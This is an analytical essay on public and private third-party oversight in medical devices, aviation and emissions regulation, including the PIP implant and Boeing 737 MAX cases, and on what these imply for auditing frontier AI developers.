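# Public and private third-party oversight of regulated industries, and what it teaches about checking advanced AI

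## Who checks a regulated company, and what can go wrong

Third-party oversight is the checking of a company by a public or private body that is neither the company nor its customer. Most countries use both kinds. Government inspectors visit nuclear power stations, for example, while private accountants examine the books of publicly traded companies. In many industries, such checks came only after a disaster. The United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). In aviation, the push for oversight came partly from the young industry itself. Its leaders sought the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

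The case for compulsory checks rests on two facts. A company knows much more about its product than the people who buy it or live beside the factory, and it does not bear all the harm the product may cause. If only one of these were true, the market might be enough to keep products safe, because buyers who could see a defect would refuse the product, and a company that had to pay for every injury would look for defects itself. When both are true, a careful company spends money on safety that nobody outside can see, while a careless rival makes the same promises and spends less. Brundage and colleagues expect this pattern, which economists call adverse selection, in the market for advanced AI. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Public vs Private Bodies* that AI developers may cause severe and unpredictable harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

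Asking companies to report on themselves does not fill the gap in oversight. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, large polluters estimate their own releases of listed chemicals, generally without verification. McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, cites a 2004 study by environmental organisations which suggested that polluters under-reported their toxic releases by about 15 per cent, and that releases of some toxins were as much as five times higher than reported. The organisations were advocates, but the rules for estimating releases were so unclear that the published figures could not show whether they were right. Self-checks are still useful because a company has full access to its own records and, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), may examine itself more frankly when it does not have to publish the result.

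### Five arrangements

Most outside checks are audits, in which an auditor examines whether a company's practices or claims meet a stated standard and reaches a conclusion. Countries organise audits in several ways.

In public inspection, government employees check companies directly. For example, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff examine shipments of imported food. In other systems, private bodies inspect companies and the state supervises those bodies. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System, for example, private verifiers check the yearly carbon dioxide reports of power stations and factories. The state usually supervises private bodies through accreditation, in which an authority formally recognizes that a body is competent and independent.

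A regulator can also give the work to the company's own staff. Engineers employed by American aircraft makers, for example, approve parts of a design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. In delegation, a regulator transfers checking work to a private body or to the company's employees but keeps legal responsibility. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, insists in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) that agencies remain answerable for what the regulation is meant to achieve, even when they hand over technical tasks and rely on the results.

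In industry self-regulation, a body drawn from the industry writes and enforces rules for its members, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American brokerage firms. In voluntary outside review, companies choose to be checked even though no rule requires it. For example, manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, to certify their goods because some buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark.

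Writers disagree about who counts as an outsider. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the convention that a first-party audit is a company's audit of its own products, a second-party audit is done by or for a customer, and a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body. The paper itself uses a stricter definition, which counts anyone with an employment or contractual tie to the company as part of internal oversight. An accountant whom the company hires is therefore a third party under the convention but an insider under the stricter definition. Because the labels are used inconsistently, it is more useful to ask how a given scheme works.

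### Seven questions to ask of any scheme

1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who chooses the checker?
3. Who pays?
4. Who collects the evidence?
5. Who judges it?
6. Who sees the findings?
7. Who checks the checker?

Most of these questions come from Stein and colleagues, who compared nine oversight regimes and separated designing an audit from collecting and judging evidence. The questions about choice and payment reflect Raji and colleagues' emphasis on auditor independence.

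McAllister described in 2012 how the Emissions Trading System divided control between public authorities and the companies being checked. The European Commission wrote the guidelines for measuring and reporting emissions, and each member state set the procedure for accrediting verifiers, but the operator of each site chose and paid its own accredited verifier. The operator collected the emissions data and gave the verifier access to them. The verifier then judged whether the yearly report was free of material misstatement; an error below 2 or 5 per cent, depending on the type of site, did not count as material. The national regulator received the verifier's opinion along with the report.

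Who sees the findings often gets the least attention. Private auditors have traditionally treated their work as a service to the client, and McAllister describes a common result in which the client gets a detailed account while outsiders learn only whether it passed or failed. Many American states go further and shield voluntary environmental audits from disclosure if the company corrects its violations promptly. ACUS recommends that the public be able to learn about as much from a third-party scheme as it would from direct government inspection.

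### When the company hires its own auditor

Food suppliers in the United States typically pay the private auditors who certify them. Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, explain that this gives auditors a reason to be less rigorous, because suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get and auditors want their business. The strength of that incentive depends on a few quantities, which an example can illustrate.

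The figures are invented. An auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. The client does not meet the standard. If the auditor fails the client, the client leaves, and the auditor loses 5 × $2 million = $10 million in fees. If the auditor passes the client anyway, it keeps the $10 million and runs a one-in-ten risk that somebody exposes the false pass. Ignoring discounting (the lower value today of money that arrives later), an auditor who cares only about money will be honest if

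0.1 × penalty > $10 million, so penalty > $100 million.

The penalty has to exceed fifty times the yearly fee. A small auditing firm could not pay that much, and raising a penalty beyond what the firm can pay adds no deterrence. Regulators can change the other terms in the calculation instead.

| Change to the example | Fees lost by failing the client | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
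| None | $10 million | 1 in 10 | above $100 million |
| Client must change auditor after one more year | $2 million | 1 in 10 | above $20 million |
| Regulator rechecks far more audits | $10 million | 1 in 2 | above $20 million |
| Fee no longer depends on the verdict | nothing | 1 in 10 | any penalty at all |

For the last row, suppose that a regulator assigns the auditor for a fixed five-year term and pays it from a fund to which every company in the industry contributes. The auditor now collects $10 million whether it passes or fails the client, so even a small expected penalty makes honesty the more profitable choice. The auditor may still be careless, since a fixed fee also rewards doing as little work as possible. An experiment with the pay of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in a later section, tested such changes. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list payment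 by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible substitutes for payment by the client, but they recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

Some economists think the danger is smaller than the example suggests, because an auditor has other clients to lose. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones for this reason. Suppose that exposure in the invented case would also drive away twenty other clients, each worth $10 million. A one-in-ten chance of losing that $200 million is an expected loss of $20 million, which gives the auditor a reason to be honest even without a legal penalty. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, use DeAngelo's phrase "collateral bond" for the income from these other clients.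 They were not fully persuaded, because the argument assumes that auditors bid below cost for a new client and recover the loss later, as they learn the client's business and their work gets cheaper. Nobody had shown that auditors learn in this way to any significant degree.

Some evidence supports DeAngelo. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied the local offices of the largest accounting firms, where a single client matters most. A firm's largest client made up less than 0.2 per cent of the total sales that the firm audited, but an average client made up about 8 per cent of its local office's total. Among 2,439 American companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn of possible failure when the company was large relative to the office's other clients. Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation seemed to outweigh dependence on fees. But this result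 describes typical behaviour, and a few very large exceptions can be enough to make a system fail. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon went out of business.

Auditors can also give a false pass without meaning to, which the account above leaves out. McAllister draws on accounting research to describe bias that auditors are unaware of. Auditors can interpret vague standards in the client's favor, they come to see the client's interests as their own, and people asked to approve a company's figures are easier to satisfy than people who work out the figures themselves. Penalties cannot deter mistakes that auditors do not know they are making. Clearer standards and auditors with no ties to the client do more to prevent such mistakes.

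### The weaknesses of public inspection

A public inspector does not bill the company, so the calculation above does not apply. The best-known danger is capture, in which a checker, public or private, comes to serve the interests of those it checks. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation that suits them. Capture can happen without bribery. An inspector who deals with the same engineers for years may come to see problems as they do, and one who hopes to work for the company has a reason to judge it favorably. Low public pay strengthens that hope and makes specialists hard to keep.

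Understaffing is easier to measure. According to McAllister, 9.1 million shipments of food entered the United States in 2006. The FDA inspected 115,000 of them, about one in eighty, and sent 20,000 samples to a laboratory. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the agency responsible for offshore drilling had not inspected as often as the law required. Political pressure can reach inspectors through their funding. Fees from industry could pay for more inspectors, but companies and politicians resist the fees. In January 2011, less than a year after the spill, the oil industry and Republican lawmakers were opposing a proposal to raise the charges on offshore drilling.

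Governments can also be slow, especially when a technology changes fast. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts to follow each new generation of AI models. Public testers sometimes overlook a problem for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had published an audit measuring them. According to Raji and colleagues, the software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

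Private checkers take over some of this work, but the agency still needs its own staff. Massachusetts once estimated that a programme for cleaning up hazardous waste would need 519 government employees if the state did all the work and 324 if it relied on private professionals. It chose the professionals, and a 2005 study found only 165 employees in place. The low number could mean that the state saved money or that the programme was understaffed. McAllister, who favours private verification, concedes that an agency that lacks the money to inspect companies may also lack the money to supervise verifiers, and that officials who stop inspecting lose the knowledge they need to supervise well.

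### What there is to check in advanced AI

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An outside checker can examine a developer's models, its security, and whether it follows its own safety framework. Stein and colleagues use a similar division, but their third part is governance more broadly. From this division they derive a rule for sharing the work between public and private bodies, which is assessed in a later section.

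Checking the model means evaluating it, or testing what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. In black-box testing, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while in white-box testing, the evaluator can examine its internal workings. An evaluation produces a measurement, which supports an audit only if someone has said what result is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' safety claims were often too vague for an outsider to confirm or refute.

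Security means protecting against theft and tampering. The most important thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Ordinary computer security audits are well established, and some leading developers already commission them. Checks for dangers specific to AI systems are much less developed.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its plan, and in many cases neither can its directors or employees on other projects. An outside reviewer would check by examining internal reports, interviewing staff and inspecting technical systems. The paper distinguishes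 this compliance review, which a company with a weak plan could pass, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the plan would control the risks if everyone followed it.

The conflict of interest from the auditing example can arise in all three checks, even when no one pays a fee. Developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may therefore lose access to the next model, much as the auditor in the example loses five years of fees.

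## Medical devices: private certifiers in Europe and a federal agency in the United States

The European Union and the United States regulate many of the same medical devices, but different kinds of organisation decide whether a device can be sold. In the EU, the maker of a risky device needs a certificate from a notified body, a private or semi-private organisation that a member state authorises to certify products before sale. (The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a similar task for some AI systems.) In the United States, employees of the FDA decide. Several researchers have compared the results, but European law required less evidence than American law in the years they studied, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from who does the checking.

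### Two routes for one stent

Suppose a company has a new coronary stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. Europe and the United States both put stents in Class III, their highest risk class.

To sell the stent in Europe, the company first picks a notified body, which can be any in the Union with authority to certify this kind of device, and pays the rates that body sets. The notified body audits the factory's quality system, meaning the company's procedures for designing, making and testing its products. It also examines the technical file, including the clinical evidence. For a new Class III implant, a panel of experts appointed by the European Commission may comment on the notified body's assessment but cannot block the certificate. Once it has the certificate, the company puts the CE mark on the stent and can sell it in every member state. The notified body then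 returns at least once a year. According to Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych*, certification can now take 13 to 18 months.

European certification used to be quicker because the company needed less evidence. Under the directives that applied until 2021, a notified body could certify a high-risk device after fairly limited testing (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*). The manufacturer had to show that the device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

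In the United States, the same company needs the FDA's permission even to try the stent on patients. After the trial, it applies for premarket approval, the agency's strictest procedure, and pays a fee set by federal law. The standard fee was about $540,000 in the 2025 financial year, with a large reduction for small companies. FDA staff review the evidence, usually inspect the factory, and may ask a committee of outside specialists for advice. By law they have 180 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Kramer and colleagues describe a consultant's study of applications from 2003 to 2007, in which reviews took an average of 513 days and companies amended their applications an average of 13 times. The FDA approved 31 of the 38 applications it had decided.

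The fee is a small part of the cost. In a survey funded by the device industry, companies put the average total cost of bringing such a device to market at $94 million, and attributed $75 million of it to stages connected with FDA approval. Kramer and colleagues place little weight on the survey, because the companies that answered were not a random sample and nobody verified their figures.

Manufacturers pay the organization that reviews their devices in both systems, but in the United States they cannot take their next product to a competitor of the FDA. In Europe they can change notified bodies, although current EU rules limit their ability to shop around. They may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier refusals.

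### Earlier access and more recalls

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (2016). They traced 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of these, 77 reached the American market first. The other 232 reached Europe first, and 103 of those had no American approval.

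Regulators or manufacturers issued alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices that reached Europe first (27 per cent) and for 11 of the 77 that reached the United States first (14 per cent). After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and other differences, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices that reached Europe first. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be modest or very large. *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*, in Cardiac Rhythm News, gives a ratio of 4.6 for recalls alone.

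These figures do not show that European approval caused the extra recalls. Companies chose where to launch, and they may have taken less finished designs to Europe because they could sell them there sooner. A device launched first in the United States had already been through whatever testing the FDA required, and some of its faults may have been found before it reached Europe.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A recall may affect a handful of patients or millions, and it happens only if somebody notices the fault. Kramer and colleagues give the example of the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The FDA had received 679 reports about it without identifying a specific problem, and the recall came three months after doctors published a series of cases.

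A consulting firm counted differently and reached a different answer in a report for an American industry association. The firm estimated that the EU had about 105 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, roughly as many as the United States. Since Europe had approved more devices, its rate per device would have been lower. But the EU had no central register of recalls, so the consultants had to scale up figures from a few member states. Kramer and colleagues reviewed this report and 19 other studies before Hwang's was published, and could not say which system served patients better.

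European patients did get many devices earlier. Of the 206 devices in Hwang's sample that reached both markets, 129 came to Europe first. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median gap of 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval in the United States, and one month for devices that the FDA could clear because they resembled older ones. Three years can matter a great deal to someone with a failing heart if the device works, but often nobody outside the company could tell whether it did. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of the devices as major innovations and found published results of the main trial for only 37.

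Grennan and Town (2019), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh early access against better information, using monthly records of the stents that American and European hospitals bought between 2004 and 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents that reached both markets came to Europe ten months earlier. But only 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published clinical trial, against 85 per cent of those with FDA approval. The published trials of the Europe-only stents were also smaller, averaging 280 patients against 1,313 for the FDA-approved stents.

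Grennan and Town also found that when a stent was in an American trial, its use in European hospitals grew and became steadier over time, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. The use of stents outside such trials showed neither pattern. European patients were benefiting from tests that only American law required. In their model, which counts the value of stents to patients as well as the costs to companies, Europe would have gained 3 to 7 per cent by requiring more testing before sale. Under the best policy, trials would have been at least 16 months longer than European law required, and American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from that policy. The estimate covers one product in one decade, and cardiologists follow new trials unusually closely.

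Neither study isolates the effect of using private certifiers. Grennan and Town attribute the difference in testing to the law, because the FDA required proof that a high-risk device was effective as well as safe, while notified bodies certified only its safety. FDA staff under the European standard would not have demanded the large trials either. The comparison is good evidence for demanding more data, but experiments such as the one with pollution auditors in Gujarat are better evidence about private checking.

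The other reason so little is known about the quality of notified bodies' work is that the bodies generally did not release the data behind their decisions. To compare the evidence behind European and American approvals, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, had to replace the European files with Austrian assessments written to decide whether public insurance should pay. British researchers whom Kramer and colleagues cite asked manufacturers directly for information on 192 withdrawn or recalled devices and obtained it for four.

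### The PIP breast implants

The worst known failure of a notified body involved a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had approval to fill its breast implants with silicone gel from a single supplier, but in late 2002 it began using an unapproved gel it made itself. This gel could cause inflammation and make the implants rupture early. Tens of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

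PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. Its auditors examined PIP's quality system and the implants' design on paper, and visited the factory about once a year. They announced these visits in advance, and PIP hid its own gel before they came. The auditors did not test finished implants or compare the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. According to the French medical journal Prescrire, inspectors from the French medicines agency discovered the fraud in 2010.

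Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do under the old directive. The court answered in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The law firm Bristows notes that the court also allowed them some discretion over how they worked, so long as they acted with due diligence. National law still determined whether injured patients could claim damages.

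The dispute was then about whether TÜV's auditors had had such evidence. French judges disagreed about TÜV's liability for ten years. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned the judgment. France's highest civil court cancelled the appeal court's decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In January 2021 an appeal court in Versailles found for TÜV. A month later another French Cour d'appel (2021) found against it. That court reasoned that a simple comparison of gel purchases with implants produced would have revealed an obvious mismatch over several years, and that this would have called for unannounced visits, which would have exposed the hidden gel.

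France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, largely settled the matter in May 2023. PIP's accounts, which the auditors had been able to see, showed that it had bought too little approved gel for its output, and none in 2004. The court held that these figures were enough to justify an unannounced visit (Cour de cassation, 2023). In a companion ruling, it rejected a lower court's finding that TÜV's failings had allowed PIP to use the CE mark from April 2001. It reasoned that the fraud had not yet begun then, and that the lower court itself thought auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the outcome as final confirmation of TÜV's liability, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed how far the earlier appeal judgments had differed.

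PIP chose and paid TÜV, so TÜV had the conflict of interest described in the previous section. But the French courts based their rulings on carelessness and did not need to find that the auditors had favoured a client. TÜV may have been reluctant to ask intrusive questions that no rule required because it wanted to keep PIP as a client. A government inspector who announced each visit and never checked PIP's purchases would also have missed the fraud. The public agency that caught PIP did so more than seven years after the fraud began.

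### Hip implants and the FDA's own weaknesses

Most American devices do not go through the demanding procedure in the stent example. About two-thirds of new devices are exempt from FDA review. For most of the rest, the manufacturer uses a route called 510(k), after a section of the law, and must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route usually requires no clinical trial, and its fee is a small fraction of the fee for premarket approval.

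A private certifier in Europe and the FDA in the United States both let through the ASR hip, an implant with a metal ball that turned in a metal cup, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. In 2005 the FDA cleared the version for total hip replacement through 510(k) because it was similar to older hips, without requiring a clinical trial first. Too many patients needed a second operation, and in 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR hips, which surgeons had implanted in roughly 93,000 people worldwide. *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* names the DePuy hips alongside PIP as a scandal that led the EU to rewrite its rules.

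The ASR was not an isolated case. Between 2003 and 2007, according to Kramer and colleagues, the FDA cleared 228 Class III devices through 510(k), although Class III devices are supposed to need premarket approval. Of 113 recalls for the gravest dangers between 2005 and 2009, 80 were of devices cleared through 510(k). That count exaggerates the problem, since 510(k) handles many times more devices than premarket approval does. According to an industry-funded report, serious recalls affected only 0.16 per cent of devices cleared through 510(k), against 0.85 per cent of those with premarket approval, which are riskier to begin with. Still, *From Registry to Reality* notes that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, called for an end to 510(k) because the route could not assure safety and effectiveness.

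Public review does not guarantee good evidence even on the strict route. Kramer and colleagues describe an analysis of 123 studies that manufacturers submitted for premarket approval of heart devices. Only 27 per cent assigned patients to treatments at random. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices* (Marcus, Payne and colleagues, 2016) covers devices in general. Of the 99 devices it followed that gained FDA clearance or approval, 43 did so before anyone had published a clinical study of them.

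Since the late 1990s the FDA has also accredited private organisations to review some 510(k) applications. The manufacturer chooses a reviewer and pays it instead of the agency. The reviewer recommends a decision, and FDA staff then have 30 days to make the final one. Congress at first excluded permanent implants and life-supporting devices, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Only a small share of applicants have used the programme. FDA staff often repeated much of the outside reviewer's work, so a manufacturer that paid for a private review could not be sure of saving time. In 2017 the agency agreed with industry to end routine repeat reviews. A similar scheme for private factory inspections attracted very few manufacturers. In both schemes, rechecking the reviewers' work removed most of the benefit of delegating it, but the FDA did not trust the reviewers enough to accept their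 work unchecked.

### Stricter supervision and a shortage of certifiers

The EU began tightening its system before it changed the law. In 2013 the European Commission issued a recommendation on audits, including unannounced visits, because notified bodies were interpreting the same rules differently. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* describes the recommendation as a response to PIP.

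The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in May 2021, made unannounced visits by notified bodies compulsory at least once every five years, in addition to yearly audits. The notified body must also test a sample of the product. For Class III devices, it must check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials bought or made matches the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

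The regulation also placed the certifiers under closer supervision. Each member state still designates its own notified bodies, but experts from the Commission and other member states now take part in assessing them. Every existing notified body had to apply again. About eighty existed at the time of the PIP scandal. About twenty had qualified when the regulation took effect, and about fifty had by 2025.

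Fewer certifiers now had more work on each device. Products already on sale also needed new certificates, backed by stronger clinical evidence. By October 2022 notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. Manufacturers warned that hospitals would run out of devices when the old certificates lapsed in May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers that applied in time, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

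The shortage of notified bodies was only one cause. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* also cites strict rules without clear guidance and the lack of any exemption for older products. Still, the episode is a warning for any government that expects a private market to supply checkers quickly, because the EU already had dozens of experienced certifiers and still had too few for years after it raised the standard for them. One benefit of the shortage may have been that notified bodies found it easier to refuse a certificate, since a body with a long queue of applicants has less reason to fear losing a client.

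### The December 2025 proposal

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax parts of the regulation. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* and Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describe the main changes to the work of notified bodies:

| | Current rules | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Expires after five years at most | No fixed expiry; periodic reviews that depend on risk |
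| Routine audits | At least once a year | Every two years if there are no warning signs |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | When safety data justify one or an authority asks |
| Remote audits | Only in exceptional circumstances | Allowed routinely |
| Reporting of certain serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |

Some medical software would also move to the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare compliance themselves, without a notified body. In return, authorities could call for extra scrutiny of any device if they had good reason for concern, which they can now do only for certain high-risk products. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Commission wants to limit assessments to about 110 days.

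The argument for the proposal is that it would let notified bodies shift scarce time from routine checks of familiar products to new and risky ones. The change to unannounced audits is harder to defend after PIP, where TÜV's auditors did not act on the evidence in the company's accounts. Unannounced visits on a fixed schedule do not depend on an auditor noticing a problem first.

In April, Yeo (2026) reported in *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk* that notified bodies object to the changes, which they say would increase the risk to public health. Notified bodies would also lose income because they would do fewer audits, so their opinion is not neutral.

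The European Parliament broadly supports the reform. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* reports that the Parliament's lead negotiator published a draft report in July 2026 with more than 130 amendments. Some would simplify the rules further, and others would restore duties that the Commission wanted to drop. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier audits, including those done in other member states, and to halve their fees for small companies that make devices for children or rare diseases. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December. It must then negotiate the final text with the member states'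 governments, and the 2017 rules remain in force in the meantime.

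## Aircraft: checks delegated to the manufacturer's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets engineers on Boeing's payroll decide on its behalf whether most parts of a new Boeing aircraft meet federal safety rules. These engineers have a much closer tie to the manufacturer than the outside reviewers of medical devices, whose opinions the FDA was reluctant to accept without rechecking. American airlines built up an excellent safety record under this arrangement, but the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX under it. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

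### Three certificates and 1,500 representatives

An airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate confirms that the company can build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which rules the design must meet. It then writes plans for showing that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test, and carries them out. Someone acting for the government examines the results and makes a "finding of compliance". FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate. For a new version of an old design, the agency concentrates on what has changed. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was the twelfth variant of an aircraft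 dating from 1967.

The FAA mostly delegates findings of compliance. American regulators have delegated in some form since the 1920s, according to *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, each of whom dealt with a contact at the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it authorises a company, and an experienced company then picks its own representatives. The FAA created ODA in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them. They were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but they dealt with the agency's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. AI developers' internal safety teams also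 test their own employer's product, usually without a duty to represent a regulator's interests.

The FAA chooses the rules and makes all final decisions. It delegates mainly analysis and testing, and the Department of Transportation estimates that company representatives do about 94 per cent of that work, which it describes as routine and lower in risk. Using a broader measure, the department's inspector general found that four American manufacturers approved 94 per cent of all certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Neither figure measures how important the remaining 6 per cent is. Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved in every step of an audit, which describes the legal responsibility better than the daily work.

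### What it would cost to stop

In March 2019, two weeks after the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. That is $180,000 per employee, so it is presumably an annual cost. That July, Senator Susan Collins, who chaired an appropriations subcommittee, said the FAA had 44,000 employees and a budget of $17 billion. Ending delegation would therefore have increased its staff by nearly a quarter and its budget by about a tenth.

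Elwell gave this estimate while defending delegation, and it describes the most expensive alternative. Supervising the representatives properly would cost far less. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 42 employees, one for every 36 representatives, and only about 23 of them were engineers. Doubling the office would have taken about 42 more people, less than 0.5 per cent of Elwell's 10,000.

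Expertise is an obstacle as well as money, because the people who know most about a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it. In an internal survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight. Among respondents from the aircraft certification service, 54 per cent thought the agency delegated inappropriately. Only a quarter of the staff replied to the survey, so its percentages are uncertain.

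### The software that brought down two aircraft

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push it down. MCAS acted on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On both fatal flights, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

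Aircraft designers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, according to its worst likely effect. A higher rating requires more backup and attracts more attention from the regulator. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, and FAA guidance allowed four seconds for this. But in a Boeing simulator in 2012, a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to do so and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

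Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed.

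In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. The new version also worked at low speed, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

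Knowledge of the redesign was uneven inside the FAA:

| FAA office | Its task | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots at the Seattle certification office | Checking how the aircraft handled | In 2016, through test flights |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervising Boeing's representatives | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting pilot training | After the first crash |

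Meanwhile the FAA increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The work it first kept and later delegated included the safety documents for MCAS.

### Delegation, disclosure and the FAA's own judgement

The official reviews agreed on many of the facts but drew different conclusions about delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not been able to judge Boeing's work on MCAS independently. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary thought the certification system was basically sound and wanted to improve delegation, not end it. Democratic staff investigators in the House, who looked only at Boeing's ODA, blamed capture. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG, found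 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was weak and did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

These reviews describe three kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

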